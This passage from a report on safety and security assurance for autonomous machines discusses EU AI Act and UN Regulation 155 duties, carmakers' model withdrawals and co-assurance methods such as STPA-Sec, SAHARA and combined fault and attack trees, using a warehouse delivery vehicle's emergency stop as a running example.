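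The article lists attacks on learned components that Regulation 155 does not, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If the delivery vehicle's detector counted as high-risk, its maker would need defences against both, where appropriate. But the article does not set a pass mark, such as the share of doctored pictures in which the detector must still find the person.

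These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The act also leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own approval laws, so Article 15, the duty that explicitly covers attacks on learned components, won't directly bind their makers. Europe has, however, required carmakers to protect radio links and software updates for several years.

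### Late rules and low figures

The dates fit the idea that engineers neglected security because few rules required it. ISO 26262 and DO-178C were more than seven years old when the survey opened. Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434 and NASA's protection standard all came after it closed. Before ISO/SAE 21434, carmakers had only a guide, SAE J3061, which the standard replaced.

But a shared cause could also explain both the late rules and the low figure. If few people worried about attacks on machines, engineers would not have tested for them and committees would not have written rules about them.

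The results for the other properties are also evidence against the simple explanation that engineers check what the rules require. These rules contain few requirements for performance, yet engineers checked it more often than any other property. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report that guidance on verifying autonomous systems came years after the survey. More than half of the respondents had nevertheless already checked the autonomous functions specifically. Only 24% of respondents reported a certified system, so most were probably not subject to any rule enforced through certification.

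Much of the difference probably comes from what customers can notice. A warehouse manager will complain on the first day if the vehicle makes 31 deliveries an hour instead of 40, but she can't see that its emergency stop accepts forged commands. Rules matter more for properties that buyers can't judge for themselves.

### Did obligation change practice?

The clearest sign that Regulation 155 had an effect is that manufacturers stopped selling some cars. Volkswagen dropped the Up and the Transporter T6.1 van because adapting them would have cost too much, according to *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, 2024). Porsche ended European sales of the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that compliance would have meant redeveloping their electrical architecture.

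Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported that the petrol Macan would remain on sale in Britain, where the rule did not yet apply. This suggests that the rule contributed to the end of EU sales, since Porsche would have had less reason to keep selling the car in Britain if buyers had lost interest. Porsche also told Autocar that the EU's vehicle safety law was the main reason for the withdrawal.

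Older designs had easier terms. For approvals first issued before July 2024, a maker that could not have followed the new management process could instead show that it had given security adequate attention during development. It could also replace a technically impossible defence with another suitable one. Porsche still withdrew the cars, which suggests that the remaining requirements were demanding, or at least that meeting them cost more than the sales were worth. The Macan had been on sale since 2014 and the Up for about 12 years, so the makers had little to gain from redesigning them.

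However, these withdrawals don't show that anyone tested the remaining cars more thoroughly. A maker can drop an old model without trying to attack it. Newer models also tend to have more wireless connections, which give an attacker more ways in.

Better evidence would be the number of security tests each maker ran before and after 2022, and the number of flaws those tests found. Approval authorities already receive some of this information, since makers must submit their test results and report every year on attacks, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish it. In Perforce's 2026 survey, 38% of respondents called regulations on cybersecurity approval their leading security challenge. The rule evidently creates work, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work is testing rather than paperwork.

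### When compliance replaces testing

Critics of such rules worry that engineers will do only what the auditor checks, and Regulation 155 gives some grounds for this. Suppose a carmaker documents 40 defences, one of which doesn't work, and the authority tests five at random. The chance that it tests the faulty one is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the fault is among the ten defences against the highest risks, and the authority draws all five tests from those ten, the chance rises to 50%. But if the carmaker has overlooked a threat altogether, there is no documented defence to test, and the assessor has to notice the omission.

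GAO similarly said, based on its earlier work on weapons, that testing is a better indicator of security than documents are. The Artemis I case supports this, because the contractor missed some requirements that were in the contract.

The need for approval can also delay software fixes. Dantas and colleagues cite the coordinator of a US defence research programme, who said that changing one line of aircraft software can cost millions of dollars. Under Regulation 155, makers must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's security performance, and the authority may order a further assessment. An engineer who expects another assessment might postpone a small security fix until the next big update.

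However, a compulsory rule gives security work a budget and someone responsible for it. The draft of ISO/SAE 21434 required companies to assign responsibility for security activities and get a commitment from senior management. Regulation 155 adds a penalty, because a car without approval can't be sold. Such a rule would also help the delivery vehicle's safety engineer get the tester, time and authority she needs. It would be especially useful in the many projects that start without security requirements.

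The reply is stronger than the objection for companies that previously did nothing, since even a superficial threat analysis might reveal that the emergency stop has no key. The objection matters more for companies that already tested seriously, because they might now move their specialists from attacking vehicles to writing documents. Authorities could reduce that risk by testing for threats that the maker's documents omit, as well as testing the defences they describe.

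### Rules by property

| Properties covered | Rule | Main evidence | Whom it binds, and since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and robustness | DO-178C | Tests traced to requirements, and a check for untested code | Voluntary, but regulators accept it for certification; published 2011 |
| Safety, when something malfunctions | ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, tests and a safety case | Voluntary; first published 2011 |
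| Safety and robustness, when nothing has broken | ISO 21448 | Analysis and trials of difficult scenes | Voluntary; preliminary version 2019, full standard 2022 |
| Security, where an attack affects flight safety | DO-326A | Threat analysis and evidence that defences work | Voluntary; published 2014, with European certification rules on security from 2021 |
| Security, and robustness of navigation | NASA's protection standard | Evidence that the project meets up to six requirements | NASA projects started after 1 February 2019; issued October 2019 |
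| Security | ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis, tests and a security case | Voluntary; published 2021 |
| Security | UN Regulation 155 | Management audit, the maker's tests and sample tests by the authority | Vehicle makers; in the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new cars, buses and lorries from July 2024, with later dates for small production runs |
| Safety, and security where an attack creates a hazard | ISO 10218 | Risk assessment and safety tests | Voluntary; security added in 2025 |
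| Safety, and security where an attack creates a hazard | EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical documents | Makers of machinery, from January 2027 |
| Security | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment, regular tests and updates | Makers of connected products; reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 |
| Performance (as accuracy), robustness and security | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Technical documents and stated accuracy | Makers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

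## Can safety and security be assured together?

The delivery vehicle's safety case relies on the assumption that only the supervisor can release a stopped vehicle, but testing that assumption requires security work. Researchers have proposed many co-assurance methods, which would get the findings from that work to the people who need them. They disagree about whether safety and security should share one process, and have published little evidence on how well any method works.

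### What separates the two fields

Johnson and Kelly (2019) write in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that safety engineers value openness, while security engineers regard hiding information as a legitimate defence. This causes trouble when they work on the same document. A vehicle's safety case has to explain to an inspector exactly what could go wrong, and a thief or a dismissed employee could use the same explanation to plan an attack.

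The two professions also expect different causes of harm. Safety engineers usually assume that failures are random and that operators mean well, while security engineers assume intelligent opponents who keep changing their methods. In the warehouse, a safety engineer would plan for a supervisor who presses the wrong button, and a security engineer would plan for a supervisor who has taken a bribe.

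Safety and security engineers even define "risk" differently. In safety, it usually combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. Security engineers also consider things like an attacker's motives, partly because the likelihood of an attack is so hard to estimate. The two teams may therefore mean different things when they call a problem "high risk".

Finally, Johnson and Kelly say that safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams are small and short of skilled people. They cite two surveys on the security of software applications, so the same imbalance on robot or vehicle projects is plausible but not well measured. The imbalance matters because some joint methods consist mainly of meetings, and a security engineer shared among several projects can't attend every safety meeting.

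### STPA-Sec starts from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control, not just as the result of broken parts. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended it to attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. For the emergency stop, a team might work through it like this:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, a halt in deliveries or a stolen parcel.
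2. Identify the states that could lead to a loss. For example, the vehicle is free to move while a mechanic has his arm under the chassis.
3. Draw who controls what. The supervisor sends stop and release commands by radio, the vehicle's controller cuts or restores power to the motor, and the vehicle reports back whether it has stopped.
4. Find the unsafe control actions by asking when it would be dangerous to give each command, withhold it or give it late. A release is unsafe while the mechanic is under the vehicle, and a stop is unsafe if it arrives too late.
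5. Ask how each unsafe action could come about, by accident or through an attack. The supervisor might select the wrong vehicle, or an attacker might forge a release. An attacker could also send a false report that the repair is finished, so that the supervisor sends a genuine release at the wrong moment.

Engineers who think only about forged commands can easily miss the false report, because the command in this attack is real. The method also encourages them to remove the dangerous state instead of blocking threats one by one. For example, a physical key that disconnects the motor protects the mechanic whether the release is forged, mistaken or prompted by a false report. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) argues more generally that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats, and that threats change over time.

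*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) applied STPA-Sec to a car system. According to Johnson and Kelly, it found that the method worked best in the concept phase, when engineers are deciding what to build, and was not enough on its own for co-assurance. STPA-Sec can miss implementation mistakes because a diagram with an arrow labelled "release command" doesn't show, for example, that the engineers forgot to switch on the radio module's authentication.

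The method also leaves out security problems that don't affect safety, such as someone reading customers' addresses. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, adds security constraints and connects the abstract diagram to real components. The order of the steps may be another weakness, since engineers look for attacks only after analysing the safety risks. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* notes that few studies have examined whether this approach could be improved.

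### SAHARA rates each threat

Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (SAHARA), published in 2015, adds security to the kind of hazard rating that car engineers already use. Safety and security specialists work together through a list of prompts to find possible threats. They rate each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker would need and by how serious the result would be. Threats that are easy to carry out and could do great harm get the highest priority, and any that could endanger people also go into the hazard analysis.

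For the emergency stop, the ratings might look like this:

| Threat | Resources | Know-how | Threat level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded release command | A cheap radio | Some technical knowledge | Could crush a mechanic | High |
| Jamming the radio link | A cheap transmitter | Very little | Halts deliveries, if the vehicle stops when it loses the signal | Medium |
| Replacing the vehicle's software | Specialist tools and time alone with the vehicle | Detailed knowledge of the design | Could injure anyone nearby | Medium |

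The team doesn't have to guess how many attacks will happen each year, which helps when nobody has reliable figures. But the ratings can quickly go out of date. If someone publishes a program that replaces the vehicle's software automatically, an attacker no longer needs detailed knowledge, and the last threat moves up the list.

Johnson and Kelly like that SAHARA gets both professions to use the same terms, but point out that the meetings take a lot of time and that the method assumes everyone present is competent. If no security specialist can come, the safety engineers may guess at the entries in the know-how column.

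*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classifies SAHARA as a component-based method, in contrast to system-based methods such as STPA-Sec, which emphasize interactions between components more. A team using SAHARA might therefore examine the radio and the supervisor's screen separately and miss the false repair report, which depends on how the vehicle, the screen and the supervisor interact.

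### Combined fault and attack trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and breaks it down into the failures that could cause it. An attack tree breaks an attack down into steps in the same way. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) says that the simplicity and wide use of both trees encouraged researchers to merge them. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together and found that half combined the two kinds of tree.

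For the emergency stop, a combined tree could look like this:

- The vehicle moves while a mechanic is under it. This requires both:
  - A mechanic is under the vehicle.
  - The vehicle accepts a release command. This requires either:
    - The supervisor releases the wrong vehicle by mistake.
    - An attacker sends a release. This requires both:
      - The attacker gets onto the radio network.
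      - The vehicle accepts a false command, which is either a replayed recording or a new forgery.

Engineers can identify the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident, called minimal cut sets. There are three here, and all involve the mechanic. The first also includes the supervisor's mistake, the second network access and a replay, and the third network access and a forgery. Requiring a physical key to restore power would block all three. Encrypting the radio network might block only the two that involve an attacker.

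The trees also allow calculations, but accidents and attacks need different rules. Suppose that an attacker who is already on the network has a 30% chance of succeeding with a replay and a 20% chance with a forgery. If these were independent accidents, the chance of at least one would be:

0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44

Kolb and colleagues explain that attack trees use the larger of the two values, 0.3, because the attacker picks the better route. That is reasonable if the attacker gets only one attempt. An attacker who can try a forgery after a replay fails would have a 0.44 chance of succeeding if the outcomes are independent. The right rule depends on how much time the attacker has and whether anyone notices the first attempt.

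Events that depend on each other cause a larger error. If a mechanic is under the vehicle 1% of the time, engineers can multiply the chance of a mistaken release by 0.01 to get the chance that one happens while he is there, provided that mistakes are no more likely during repairs. But an attacker who can see the repair bay will wait for the mechanic. Multiplying by 0.01 would make the attack look 100 times less likely to hurt the mechanic than it is. Johnson and Kelly list dependence between events as a weakness of these trees and warn that it may lead engineers to misidentify the routes of attack.

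Some versions treat attacks and failures as the same kind of event. Engineers can then use their existing fault-tree software but, as Kolb and colleagues point out, can no longer study how safety and security affect each other. Trees that add attacks only beneath the faults leave out anything the attacker does after causing the fault. For example, a thief might stop the vehicle in a quiet aisle to take a parcel, but a tree that ends with "vehicle stops" would not include the theft.

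### When the stop command needs a key

Safety and security measures can support each other, as the mechanic's physical key does, but they can also conflict. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. When they modelled the door in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems, they could satisfy both requirements only by assuming that a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time. People still had to decide how the door should handle the conflict.

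The emergency stop has a similar problem. The engineers decide to authenticate every command with a secret key, so that nobody can forge one. Checking a command takes 50 milliseconds. At two metres per second, the vehicle travels an extra:

2 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.1 m

Dantas and colleagues give added communication delay as an example of how a security measure can break a safety assumption. The delay is minor here because a supervisor who takes a second to react has already let the vehicle travel two metres. It matters more if the engineers add the same check to the vehicle's automatic braking. In trials, the vehicle stopped 2.3 metres short of a person, and the requirement was at least two metres. One check would reduce the distance to 2.2 metres, which still meets the requirement, but four checks in sequence between the detector and the brakes would reduce it to 1.9 metres.

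An expired key is much more dangerous than the delay, because the vehicle will reject a genuine stop command as it would a forged one and keep moving.

Stop and release commands don't have to follow the same rule, however. A false release can injure someone, while a false stop usually just delays deliveries. The engineers could let the vehicle obey any stop command immediately but require a valid key for every release:

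| Event | Key required for both commands | Key required only for release |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine stop, expired key | Vehicle keeps moving | Vehicle stops |
| Forged stop | Vehicle keeps working | Vehicle stops, and deliveries suffer |
| Forged release | Vehicle stays stopped | Vehicle stays stopped |
| Genuine release, expired key | Vehicle stays stopped | Vehicle stays stopped |

The second design is safer, but it lets anyone on the network halt the fleet. The engineers can limit the damage by restricting access to the network, recording where each command came from and alerting the supervisor to unexplained stops. They should not let the vehicle restart itself when it decides that a stop was forged, because that would bring back the problem of the expired key.

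Neither rule helps if someone jams the radio, because the stop command never arrives. The engineers could have the office send an authenticated "permission to move" message several times a second, and make the vehicle stop if it receives none for half a second. The vehicle would also stop if the key for these messages expired. At full speed, it could travel another metre before it reacts to the missing messages, so this is only a backup for the stop command.

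With this backup, an attacker can halt a vehicle by jamming its radio, whether or not stop commands need a key. Accepting stop commands without a key therefore gives little extra power to someone in the warehouse with a jammer, but more to an intruder on the network, who might stop every vehicle from another building.

The compromise also changes the security requirement. The original version required the vehicle to reject forged stop and start commands, and the new design deliberately fails half of it. A penetration tester who didn't know the reason would report a fault, and an engineer who corrected it would make the vehicle less safe. Both teams have to agree on the new requirement and record why they chose it.

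### One process or two teams?

Johnson and Kelly oppose merging safety and security into one process. They argue that unified methods ignore real differences between the fields, and say that this is the main reason none has been widely adopted. They also make three more specific objections:

- Few people know both subjects well. A safety engineer who judges a security problem alone may be overconfident because he doesn't know what he has missed.
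- A single measure of risk hides uncertainty. The same score could describe brake wear, which engineers have measured for years, and an attack whose likelihood nobody knows.
- Security changes faster. Several major software patches may arrive in less time than it takes to repeat a joint analysis.

They propose independent co-assurance, in which two teams work separately but exchange findings at agreed points. Both teams follow the same five principles, which Johnson and Kelly adapted from software safety. The teams define requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them into smaller ones, show that the software satisfies them, deal with any new dangers the software introduces, and seek more confidence where the software contributes more to the risk. The teams also link their records, so that when a vulnerability changes, they update every hazard connected with it.

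For the delivery vehicle, the exchanges might include:

| Stage | Safety team tells security team | Security team tells safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Only the supervisor may release a stopped vehicle | Anyone on the radio network could send a release |
| Design | A stop must work even if a key has expired | Checking a command takes 50 milliseconds |
| Before launch | Which version of the software passed the stopping trials | What the penetration test found |
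| After sale | Planned changes to the braking software | A newly published flaw in the radio |

Car makers already have a limited exchange between safety and security work. According to Dantas and colleagues, engineers using the draft of the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434 were to derive the safety impact of an attack from the safety standard ISO 26262. So the security team doesn't have to invent its own scale for injuries.

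*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes clearer Chinese terms for safety and security, also argues for keeping the concepts separate. It says that a security flaw can defeat a safety argument without being a safety problem itself. It cites British government guidance that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. That guidance requires the safety team to take account of security findings, but doesn't require the safety and security teams to use the same process.

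The best reply starts from Young and Leveson's argument that both fields exist to prevent losses. The compromise over the emergency stop came from comparing the consequences of a false stop with those of a false release, which is easier when safety and security specialists work from the same diagram. If the teams worked separately, the security team might specify a key for every command, and the safety team might not discover the problem until the next exchange, after the company had ordered the radios. Johnson and Kelly themselves acknowledge that keeping the fields apart has led engineers to discover conflicts late, when changes cost more.

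Johnson and Kelly's other arguments also apply to their own proposal, independent co-assurance. A small security team that has no time for joint meetings will also struggle to prepare and read the exchanges. The lack of adoption they see in unified methods also applied to independent co-assurance in 2019, when they presented it as a candidate solution and reported no trial of it.

Independent co-assurance also depends on assurance cases, which are hard to maintain. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners. Seven said that the clear structure of a safety case helped people communicate. But the participants rated navigating large cases as the biggest challenge, followed by keeping them up to date as the software changed. Adding security would make the cases larger, and every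 newly discovered flaw could require another update. The sample is too small, and was recruited too much through the researchers' own contacts, to show how common these problems are, but they directly affect the documents that the two teams would exchange.

A project can combine the two approaches by using a joint method early and separate teams later. A presentation published by INCOSE (2021), a professional body for systems engineers, places STPA-Sec in the conceptual stage of development, which fits the result of the car trial. Safety and security engineers could draw the control diagram and settle the rules for stop and release together. Specialists could then test the brakes and attack the radio separately, sharing findings as they go. A small company with one engineer for both subjects would do better to use a joint method and hire an outside penetration tester.

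### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence for joint methods comes from case studies, in which researchers apply a method to an example and describe the result. These can show that engineers can use a method, but not whether it finds more problems than separate analyses would. Kolb and colleagues surveyed research up to 2020 and found no large case studies. The largest tree they list has 24 gates, the points where branches join, and even the small tree for the mechanic's accident has four. They also conclude that researchers still don't understand well how safety and security affect each other.

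*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* describes a comparison on autonomous vehicles between STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, two methods that cover both safety and security. STPA-Sec was stronger on the interaction between people and technology, while CHASSIS focused more on information flows and what attackers might do. The comparison could help a team choose a method, but it doesn't show how many real weaknesses either one would find.

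*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared fault trees, STPA and a third safety method, which examines how each part can fail. No similar experiment appears to have compared joint with separate assurance of safety and security. Researchers could run one by planting ten weaknesses in the delivery vehicle's design, giving that design to teams randomly assigned to a joint or separate process, and counting the weaknesses each team finds in a fixed number of hours.

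A more recent paper, *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), presents software that combines safety and security models into attack-fault trees. In a two-hour workshop, experts saw presentations, discussed the approach and answered two surveys. They all had at least three years' experience of safety modelling, but some had only one year's experience of security modelling. They were well placed to judge whether safety engineers would find the software useful, but less so to notice missing attacks. The workshop measured how relevant and applicable they thought the approach was, but did not test whether it made a system safer or more secure.

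A joint analysis also has to lead to tests, and in 2021 these had many gaps too. VALU3S, a European project with about 40 companies, universities and research institutes, reviewed 53 methods for checking automated systems. Ferrari and Schlick (2021), in *Identified gaps and limitations of the V&V methods listed in D3.1*, report 400 gaps, an average of 7.5 per method. Attack injection, in which engineers introduce an attack to see how the system responds, averaged 11.3, the most of any category.

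These totals are a poor measure of quality, because a high licence fee and a failure to detect an attack each count as one gap. Contributors who examined a method more closely may also have listed more problems. The report also gives inconsistent figures for penetration testing, with 15 gaps in the text and five in a table. The detailed description lists five, and the overall total of 400 is correct only with five.

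One method in the review tests how well automated cars withstand attacks that affect safety. Ferrari and Schlick report that the method still needed a suitable set of tests, a measure of how much those tests covered, and a way to combine a car's behaviour after an attack with dangerous traffic situations. A team could therefore do a good joint analysis of the delivery vehicle's safety and security and still lack a standard way to test what happens when someone attacks it in a crowded aisle.

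The review also includes a test that suits the emergency stop well. Testers monitor the radio link to a remotely operated robot, record and replay commands, and impersonate the real controller. This needs no large investment, but testers must adapt each attack to the system. The review does not assess STPA-Sec, SAHARA or combined trees, so it can't show which joint method is best for deciding what to test.

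The number of companies that use these methods is undocumented. Johnson and Kelly said in 2019 that none had been widely adopted, but they gave no count, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to give one. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (2020) counted 23 studies that used formal methods and seven that used STPA or related techniques, but these figures don't show how many companies use them.
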